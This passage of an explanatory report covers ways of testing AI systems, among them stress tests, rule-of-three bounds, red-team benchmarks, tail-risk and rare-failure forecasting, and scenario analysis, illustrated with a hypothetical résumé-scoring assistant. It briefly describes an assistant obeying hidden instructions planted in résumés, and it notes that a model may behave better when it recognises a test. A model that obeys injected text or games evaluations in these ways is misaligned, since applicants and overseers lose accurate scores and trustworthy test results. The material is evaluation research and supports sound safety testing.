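3. They shuffled the options. Without images, GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 70.9%.
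4. They replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5 fell to 20.0% without images and rose to 90.9% with them. In a variant, they replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without images then rose to 42.9%, although "Unknown" was arguably the right answer.
5. In 40 questions, they swapped the image for one that matched a different option, which became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%.

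A sixth exercise, outside the score, examined the models' explanations. Some described features that were not in the image.

GPT-5 scored 86.6% on the *JAMA* questions with images and almost as well without them, so the score is weak evidence that it could read medical images. On questions that required an image, it still did nearly twice as well as guessing without one. Gu and colleagues suggest that models used patterns in the text and options, or remembered questions that were already online. The image swap results also suggest this, though the researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. The shuffling test is weaker evidence because GPT-5's score fell by only ten questions out of 175.

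To compute the robustness score, the researchers gave each model a fragility value between 0 and 1 on each test, averaged the five values and subtracted the result from 1:

robustness = 1 − (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + *f*₄ + *f*₅) ÷ 5

Most of the fragility values are changes in accuracy. In the second test, the value is how far accuracy without images exceeds chance, divided by the 80 points between chance and a perfect score. GPT-5's five values are about 0.07, 0.22, 0.06, 0.17 and 0.32, which gives a robustness of 0.83. The table applies the same formula to the published results for the other models. It omits DeepSeek-VL2, which the researchers left out of the later tests because its answers were meaningless.

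| Model | Accuracy on the 175 questions, with images | Without images | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 0.82 |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.95 |

GPT-4o was the least accurate of the five models but got the highest robustness score. The score is partly justified, because GPT-4o often refused to answer when the image was missing. But its accuracy was also low to begin with, so it had less room to fall. In the image-swap test, it scored only 36.7% on the original images and 41.7% on the new ones.

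More seriously, the formula deducts marks both when a model does worse without images (the first test) and when it does well without them (the second). A model that used the images properly would therefore lose marks on the first test. The fourth test also deducts marks when a model with images does better on questions that the researchers had made easier. The individual results are therefore more informative than the combined score. The percentages are also out of date because newer models have replaced all the models tested, but a company can repeat the tests on whatever model it uses.

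### Testing the person who relies on the AI

Recruiters also come under strain when the assistant's scores go wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stress test that lowers the AI's reliability and checks whether the person still performs well. Liu tried the method on data from five earlier experiments with 1,074 participants.

In one experiment, people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. For one group, the advice fell from 80% to 20% accurate after the 20th of 30 trials. In the ten trials before the change, this group chose good moves 69.6% of the time. Their score fell to 20.8% in the next five trials, about what they would have scored by copying the AI, and recovered to 32.8% in the last five. Over those last ten trials, they kept on average 38.5% of their earlier performance. The choices they made before seeing the advice showed no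 comparable drop, so the bad advice probably caused the decline.

Experience does not fully protect people from wrong advice. In another experiment, people with an average of 15.5 years in dermatology judged 51.0% of cases correctly before they saw wrong advice and 43.9% afterwards. In a similar task about art, non-experts' accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. The art participants who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A company that simply taught recruiters to distrust the assistant could therefore lose the benefits of its good advice, so it should test recruiters with both accurate and inaccurate scores.

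Liu also shows why testers should record people's judgements before showing them advice. In a trip-planning experiment, final accuracy on cases with wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six versions of the task. Most of this variation came from the difficulty of the cases, since average accuracy was 47.3% before the advice and 45.7% after it. Without the earlier judgements, testers could have concluded that some versions left people far more vulnerable to bad advice.

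In the last experiment, a tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately but didn't make them noticeably better at handling wrong advice. A company that trains its recruiters should therefore measure their decisions, since greater self-awareness may not improve those decisions.

For the résumé assistant, testers could give recruiters a practice set of invented applicants and make some of the scores badly wrong partway through. Liu asks testers to report which human ability they wanted to protect, its starting level, how the AI's reliability changed, how long they watched and how people used the advice. So far the method has only been used to reanalyse old trials, so it still needs trials designed for the purpose.

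### Saying what a result covers

A system can withstand noise and fail on blur, so a claim of robustness means little without the conditions under which the system was tested. Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the comments led to a 44th requirement.

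One requirement is that auditors define the claim, the boundary of the system, the disturbances and failures they consider, the settings in which people will use the system, their assumptions and what they have left out. Auditors should justify these exclusions, as the Basel Committee asks banks to do when they omit an important risk. Other requirements cover the measure, the pass mark and the limitations of the evidence. The 44th requirement is that auditors say how limited access to parts supplied by other companies restricts their conclusion.

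To meet these requirements, a report would need to be more specific than "The assistant copes with long résumés." It would say that with this version of the assistant and its current converter, at least 90% of 200 English résumés lost fewer than ten points at lengths of up to eight pages. It would add that the assistant failed on longer résumés and on scans, and that the testers did not try other languages or combinations of stressors. It would also say when to test again, such as after the supplier updates the model.

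Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried the requirements in real audits. Practitioners in the survey found the requirements sensible, but this doesn't show that audits which follow them find more failures.

### Where stress tests fail

Stress tests can miss the most important stressor if it isn't on the testers' list, however well or often they run the tests. The Basel Committee found that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. Some risk managers had wanted harsher scenarios, but boards and senior managers often considered them implausible. The committee warned of a "failure of imagination" that could give banks a false sense of security.

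Mild stressors can also be harmful in combination. A five-page résumé and a two-column résumé might each score normally, while a five-page résumé in two columns fails. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten stressors at five levels each produce 50 single conditions, 1,125 pairs and 15,000 sets of three. At 200 résumés per condition, testing the sets of three would take three million uploads.

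Stressors often share a cause, so testing them separately is misleading. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a single attack can make an AI agent more likely to do harm, make the harm harder to detect and let it spread further. In their simulation, which uses invented numbers, the expected harm was 2.1 times the figure they got by estimating these three factors separately and multiplying them.

The artificial conditions in a stress test may differ from real ones. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label the parts of a street scene, such as roads and pedestrians, on digitally altered images and on real images taken at night and in bad weather. Averaged over all the alterations, performance on the altered images had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on the real ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation.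 The correlation was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial changes in brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificially damaged images are, overall, a reliable substitute for real ones. That is reasonable for ranking models roughly, but too strong for a company that needs to know whether its car's vision system works in fog. A high correlation shows only that models which do well on one set of images tend to do well on the other, and the real images could still be much harder for all of them. Similarly, a clean office scan may be a poor substitute for a phone photograph of a crumpled résumé, so testers should include some real photographs.

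Stress testing is also likely to miss deliberate attacks. Random typing errors and extra pages can show how the assistant copes with accidents, but they would be very unlikely to produce the hidden instruction in flaw (a). Nagaraj and Lee point out that bank stress tests are an imperfect model here because economic shocks don't adapt to defences as attackers do.

Finally, a system can produce stable scores that are inaccurate or used for the wrong purpose. A program that gave every résumé 50 points would pass any test of stability. Chen and Xiao found a less extreme case in two simple keyword-matching methods. Changes in presentation altered only 4.0% and 5.2% of their comparisons, yet both methods scored the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs. The résumé assistant's scores could likewise be stable while managers use them to choose whom to dismiss (c). A stress test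 would also miss the lapsed bias audit (d), and it isn't designed to find rare failures on ordinary inputs (e).

### How far a wider search helps

Defenders of stress testing can reply that testers need not rely on a short list. Reverse stress testing leads them to stressors they had not considered, and a program can search far more combinations than a person could. The two ideas also work together. If *p*(*s*) is how likely a set of conditions *s* is and *q*(*s*) is the system's performance under it, the program looks for the

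most likely *s* for which *q*(*s*) is below the acceptable level.

For the résumé assistant, the program could vary length, layout and scan quality together and search for the mildest combination that makes scores collapse. It might find the five-page, two-column failure without trying all 15,000 sets of three. This method handles combinations well if the program can detect a failure. Here it only has to compare two scores, but with free text it would need a judge, which would introduce errors of its own.

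The search helps less with stressors nobody has thought of, because someone has to specify what the program may vary. If nobody includes the applicant's language, it will never test Thai. The program also needs estimates of how likely different conditions are. The Basel Committee warned after the financial crisis that such probabilities are hard to estimate, because the statistical relationships behind them tend to break down under stress. A wider search also doesn't make artificial fog more realistic.

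A stress-testing program that adapts its inputs to exploit a system's weaknesses could find some of the changes an attacker would use. Adapting inputs this way is red-teaming, so the testers have answered the objection about adversaries by adding another practice to stress testing.

Testers who work backwards from a failure could even find flaw (c), if they started with an employee who loses a job because of a bad score. But the company bought the assistant for hiring, so the testers would have little reason to start there unless someone had already asked how else managers might use it.

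## How much does a test that finds no failures prove?

A clean result puts an upper limit on how often a system plausibly fails, and that limit depends mainly on the number of tests. Suppose testers upload 3,000 ordinary résumés to the résumé assistant and none gets an absurd score. The assistant still has flaw (e), which gives an absurd score to about one ordinary résumé in 50,000. A test of 3,000 résumés would miss this flaw 94% of the time.

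### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, testers can ask how high *p* could be before such a run of luck becomes implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

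*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. A system that failed at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, testers would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which for flaw (e) is one in 50,000, or 50 times lower. Testers would need 150,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to that rate.

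Drug companies use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it for side effects that no patient had during a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions whenever researchers report "zero events": how thoroughly they looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. The first question matters for AI too, because a judge can miss failures. If the testers' judge recognises only 60% of absurd scores, 3,000 clean trials count as about 1,800, and the bound rises to 0.17%.

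In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that how much a safety benchmark can prove depends on how rare the failure is, in reply to critics who consider such benchmarks nearly worthless. AdvBench, a common benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A clean run is about 14 times as likely if the model misbehaves on 0.5% of such prompts as if it misbehaves on 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. The table gives the chance that a test finds nothing. Most of the figures are Kaur's, and the row for flaw (e) uses the same formula.

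| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 50,000 (flaw (e)) | 99.0% | 95.9% | 81.9% | 13.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test that finds no failures can also leave a company unsure whether a fix worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to avoid a coding mistake that can leak passwords. A sample of 2,000 answers typically contained no such mistakes, whether it came from the original model or the retrained one, so it couldn't show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand answers to confirm that it had.

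### The gap between testing and use

Even a tiny failure rate produces many failures if enough people use a system, because the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula to language models but warns that it assumes independent uses under fixed conditions and no adversary.

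*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to go wrong on one prompt in 100 million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion user prompts would contain about a hundred. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that events developers never saw will become prominent once the public uses a model.

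The résumé company could rerun a whole year's 200,000 résumés, which would have a 98% chance of producing at least one absurd score. A chatbot provider that answers billions of prompts a day can't test anywhere near that many, so it needs ways to learn about failures too rare to appear in its tests.

### What counts as one trial

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and testers often have fewer of these than they think. The 3,000 résumés might be 300 originals in ten versions each. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

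1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 1,580, and the bound rises to 0.19%. Kaur recommends more exact methods where this matters, but even the rough correction is better than none.

In red-teaming, an expert who sends a hundred attacks, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would need another tester who starts without knowing what the first tried.

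Testers also need a higher bound if they make claims about many kinds of failure at once. Suppose they list 60 kinds, see some of them in 3,000 trials, and want to say that none of the others is common. The more kinds they list, the more likely it is that at least one fairly common kind will go unseen by chance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple correction that replaces the 3 with ln(60 ÷ 0.05), or about 7.1, which raises the bound for every unseen kind to 0.24%. The 60 includes the kinds that did appear, because the testers could not have known beforehand which ones would.

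Some published results mix up two kinds of trial, the prompt and the individual response. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them scored that way, so readers cannot work out how often a user would have received such a response.

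### Why one answer per input is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

Flaw (e) could arise in two ways. One résumé in 50,000 might get an absurd score every time, or every résumé might have a one-in-50,000 chance of an absurd score on each reading. If the company scores each résumé once, it will misjudge about four people a year in either case, and a test with one answer per résumé won't reveal which case it is. Scoring every résumé twice and having a person read any that got two very different scores would help only in the second case, because in the first both scores would be equally absurd.

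In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it takes only one answer to each request. Without using any jailbreak, they gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. First they took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. Then they turned on the usual randomness and collected 10,000 answers to each request. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

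| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request as a successful attack even if only one answer in 10,000 was harmful, as does any attack success rate over many tries. It is the more relevant column if thousands of users ask the same thing.

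The judge's mistakes also accumulate over so many tries. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The judge can't have been that unreliable with Olmo-3-7B, because it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests. It may have made more mistakes with the other models, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

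Small changes in wording can matter even more than repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was roughly one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rephrasing. A tester who tried only the original wording, however many times, would have greatly underestimated the risk.

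### Making rare failures common enough to count

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Importance sampling is a way to estimate a rare failure's probability from far fewer answers, by studying a version of the model that fails often and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They altered the model's internal activity as it wrote, which made harmful answers more likely.
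2. They collected answers from this unsafe version and judged them.
3. They gave each harmful answer a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated failure rate is (100 × 1/2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who took 500 answers directly from the original would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

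In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to get matching results. The method works only if the unsafe version produces the same harmful answers as the original. If the original sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low.

Reichherzer and colleagues use a related method for models that developers have retrained to be safer. They work out how the retraining changed the probability of each word, shift the model in the opposite direction until failures become common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back to the retrained model. With about 1,000 judged answers, they could estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured directly.

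Both methods require access to a model's internal workings or its exact word probabilities. Developers and anyone who runs an open model have this access. A company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't, so the résumé company might have to ask its supplier for the estimates.

### Forecasting from near misses

Importance sampling estimates the risk of inputs that testers already have. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to try to predict the risk of inputs that nobody has sent yet. If a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests but comes much closer to answering some than others, those differences suggest what might happen with 100,000.

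**Score each input.** Testers estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test input and convert it to a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher score means a riskier input. The conversion stretches the scale so that the highest scores tend to fall on a straight line in the next step.

**Fit the tail.** The testers take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all inputs would score above each one. With 1,000 inputs, the share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares:

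ln(share of inputs scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative, since fewer inputs reach the higher scores.

**Extrapolate.** Among *n* future inputs, the riskiest should have roughly the score that one input in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

The testers convert this score back into a probability with *p* = e^(−e^(−*Q*)).

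Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs gives *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −15.58. The first two rows below describe the test set and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of inputs | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |

The worst input in the test fails one time in a hundred, so a test with one answer per input would probably have found no failures. Among 100,000 inputs, the testers should expect to find an input that fails about one time in eight. Many low probabilities can also add up to a high risk. If 10,000 inputs each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

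Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

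A factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true figure were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and a company might release a product at 0.1% but withdraw it at 10%. Jones and colleagues also mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer, which is a better measure, would have taken far more computing. Importance sampling could now provide that estimate.

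Schwarzer and Niekum found a more serious weakness when they tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. A forecast can be too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input. For example, if one résumé in 5,000 mixes two languages, a test set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. The fitted line then describes only the other résumés, while 100,000 applications would include about 20 mixed ones.

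Better statistics may not solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecast based on common inputs will work if a model's behaviour on those inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose retraining the model to make its worst failures easier to predict. Retraining reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, both of them artificial (a password-guarding game and a simulated maze with traps).

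### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

After finding many failures, testers may want to know whether they have seen every kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a simple answer:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ observations

If 400 failures of the résumé assistant fall into 60 kinds, and 24 of those kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 24 ÷ 400, or 6%. This is because 24 of the 400 failures, the ones whose kind appeared only once, would have been of a new kind had they come last.

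*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes an estimate that ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find and applies it to software testing. Böhme tested a library that opens images by running a program that feeds it random inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the library had not crashed, but 447 routes through its code had each come up only once. The chance that the next input would take a new route was therefore about 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or seven in a million. After 24 hours it was below one in a million. Any undiscovered crash would lie on a new route, so these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input reveals one.

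Böhme divided by all the inputs, whereas the 6% for the résumé assistant comes from dividing by failures alone, so it is the chance that the next failure is of a new kind. If the 400 failures came from 20,000 résumés, the chance that the next *résumé* reveals a new kind of failure is 24 ÷ 20,000, or 0.12%. Both figures depend on how the testers sort failures, since someone who splits "scanned résumés" into crooked, faint and blurred scans will have more kinds that appear only once.

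The estimate is also imprecise in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds whatever the true mix of kinds. For 400 observations, it puts the estimate within about 26 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time, so an estimate of 6% could in principle mean a true value as high as 32%. The typical error is probably much smaller.

In July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied the same ratio to people instead of programs in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They divide the number of defects that trial users met only once by the total number of times trial users met any defect. They call the result a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered defect.

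The bound is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the bound averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. But the bound was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the samples, so a company that relied on a single sample would have had almost even odds of underestimating the risk. The simulation also treats every observation as an encounter with a defect, so a company that wants a figure for all users has to include those who encountered none.

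The method needs an automatic record of every encounter with a defect. Ordinary bug reports are not enough, because people often file one report for a defect that thousands have met. The result also applies only to the current version. If the résumé assistant crashes on every password-protected file, nobody learns how it would score one. Once engineers repair the crash, those files reach the model and may expose defects that the earlier bound did not cover.

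### When use stops resembling the test

All these methods assume that future use will resemble the test sample. Without that assumption, a clean test sets no limit on failures in use, however many trials it included, because the failures may all come from kinds of input that the test barely covered. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real conversations and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to what people asked. Most of the real conversations were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent attacks.

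An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. The 3,000 ordinary résumés contained no hidden text, so they provided no evidence about flaw (a). Suppose the trick then spreads online, 5% of applicants use it, and it works 65% of the time, as it did for the red team. About 3.3% of all résumés would get inflated scores, more than 30 times the 0.1% bound, even though the assistant had not changed. Jones and colleagues list adaptive attackers and new uses of models as limits of their own forecasts.

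A new use can change what counts as a failure, even if the inputs stay the same. When managers use the scores to choose whom to dismiss (c), a score that was reasonable for hiring may lead to someone losing their job. The testers' judge would have passed that score, so the 3,000 clean trials are no evidence that the new use is safe.

A model update can change the failure rate even if the inputs and their purpose stay the same, so strictly the count of clean trials goes back to zero. A company may reasonably believe that a small update changed little, but it would need new tests to support that belief. The failure rate can also differ between testing and use if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

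### Which practices produce usable samples

The rule of three works best on a random sample of real inputs, which none of the four practices automatically provides. Stress testing comes closest. If none of 200 randomly chosen six-page résumés gets an absurd score, the upper bound on their failure rate is 1.5%. To estimate the rate for all applicants, the testers would also need results for other lengths and the share of applicants who send résumés of each length. The estimate would still leave out any condition they had not tested.

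Red teams choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so their results are a poor guide to ordinary use. An automated red team that generates each attack independently, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, can support forecasts about more attacks from the same generator. A human team that adapts as it goes can't support such forecasts, but its failure to break in may still be good evidence that the system is safe. Suppose human teams break into 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A team that finds nothing then reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the teams break into 85% of safe systems, the odds fall by only a third. Companies can estimate how often a team breaks into unsafe systems by giving it one with a known weakness, but Kaur found that almost none publish the result.

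Compliance auditors can apply the rule of three to records. If they check 300 randomly chosen hiring decisions and find the required paperwork for all of them, the upper bound on the rate of missing paperwork is 1%. This doesn't measure the quality of the scores. Because the résumé company keeps no logs (d), its auditors can't draw a random sample of the assistant's past scores.

Scenario analysis involves no trials, so its results can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If ten participants list possible harms separately, a Good–Turing estimate could suggest whether an eleventh would add anything new, but not how likely the harms are. Participants can, however, identify uses and users that the test sample left out.

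## What does scenario analysis find, and what does it miss?

Scenario analysis can uncover harms before a company has built or bought anything, and it is the practice most likely to show that people will use a correct output in a harmful way. But its findings are predictions, and people disagree widely about which are likely or serious.

### From a list of people to a list of tests

Suppose the company had held a scenario session before it bought the résumé assistant. The participants first list everyone who would use the assistant or could be affected by it. Recruiters, managers and applicants come to mind quickly. Existing employees take longer to think of because they aren't applying for anything, but the company has their résumés on file.

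Next, the participants list the uses the company intends and any others they can think of. It helps to ask who else might want a score out of 100 for a person's résumé. Someone who has been through a round of redundancies might answer that a manager who has to cut five posts out of 40 would like a ranking that looks objective. The participants then trace this use to its consequences:

1. The manager uploads the résumés of all 40 employees.
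2. The assistant scores them against a job advertisement, as its designers intended.
3. An employee who joined 15 years ago has a short, outdated résumé and gets a low score.
4. The manager dismisses her, although she does her job well.

This is flaw (c), and the participants have found it before any manager has made the mistake. The software never breaks, but the manager treats a score for how well a document matches a job advertisement as a measure of how well someone works.

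Finally, the participants rate how likely and how severe each scenario is, and turn the worst ones into tests or controls. A tester could check whether the product accepts a résumé that isn't linked to a vacancy. If it does, the supplier could block such uploads. The company could also forbid managers from scoring their staff, and could start keeping logs and search them for employees' names (d).

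The exercise can distress participants if it stops at listing harms. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that shows people designing AI products what harms those products might cause. Some of the designers felt anxious or overwhelmed because the tool gave them no way to prevent those harms.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis is a more structured version of the same exercise. Engineers have long used it for aircraft and cars, and it is the method behind the ranked list of failures in the audit framework by Raji and colleagues. The analysts break a product or process into steps and ask how each step could fail and what would follow. They then rate each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, on how often it is likely to occur, and on how hard it would be to detect in time. Multiplying the three ratings gives a priority:

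risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The ratings below are invented, as participants' ratings for the résumé assistant would largely be.

| Step | Possible failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The converter extracts the text | It loses text from a scan | A good applicant ranks last | 6 | 7 | 4 | 168 |
| The model scores the résumé | It obeys hidden text | A weaker applicant gets an interview | 4 | 5 | 8 | 160 |
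| A manager uses the score | The manager uses it to choose whom to dismiss | An employee loses her job | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |

The dismissals come first in this table, but lowering their occurrence rating from 3 to 2 would reduce their priority number to 162, below that of the scans. Multiplying the ratings can also give a grave, rare harm the same priority number as a mild, common one. A company can guard against this by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority number.

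Analysts find flaw (c) only because the table includes the manager's decision as a step. A table of only the software's components would have no row for it. Wang and colleagues saw a similar habit. Before using any tool, most of their 42 participants started with ways the AI could fail, such as a wrong summary, rather than with who might use it and why. Starting from failures makes it easy to overlook harms that occur when the product works as expected, such as students using it to cheat on their homework.

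### How well people imagine harms

People asked to imagine what could go wrong with an AI system mostly think of bad answers. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States about an invented chatbot. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 kinds of failure. About half the participants read only what someone used the chatbot for, such as finding nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and said what could go wrong. The others also read about a failure, such as a recipe that contained nuts. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

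When participants had to think of failures themselves, 27.8% of their answers described poor output and 26.7% described made-up information. Few mentioned malicious use, unanticipated use or the way developers collect data. Yet people who read about failures in how others use AI tended to rate them as more likely than other kinds of failure. This suggests that many people find misuse believable but don't think of it unprompted.

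The survey may exaggerate this gap. Most of the scenarios cast the participant as the chatbot's user, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to imagine themselves causing harm. The participants were also unusually familiar with generative AI, since 93% already used it.

Participants named similar consequences whether or not they had read about a failure, but the AI's use affected their answers more. In two scenarios the chatbot failed in the same way, through poor common-sense reasoning, but participants worried about false beliefs when it was helping with a trivia night and about injury when it was suggesting recipes. They also named a wider range of harms when given concrete uses than when asked generally about AI's impact, where most answers concerned jobs, creativity and the environment. Organisers of scenario sessions should therefore describe uses in detail and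 ask specifically about misuse.

Practising with the right tool can help people list more possible harms when they later work without it. In the Farsight study, Google employees first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then practised on another product using Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Those who had practised with Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average than before, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. Those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer.

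The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly, so a longer list should also contain more of the serious harms. But the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasts, because the final exercise came straight after the practice.

### Stories and the range of harms

Stories seem to help people think of more kinds of harm. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe good and bad uses of health products, such as an app that infers mood from a person's face. One group of 15 worked without stories. A second group read one story in which the product helped someone and one in which it caused harm. A third discussed such stories with AI characters playing experts.

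| Group | Harms named | Kinds of harm | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stories | 62 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Stories | 69 | 10 | 2.93 |
| Stories and discussion | 68 | 17 | 3.70 |

Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the different kinds. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that name kind *i*, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

An entropy of 2.33 is equivalent to five equally common kinds of harm, and 3.70 to 13. Without stories, 79% of the answers fell into three kinds: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. The groups named similar numbers of harms, so the stories changed the variety of the answers more than the quantity.

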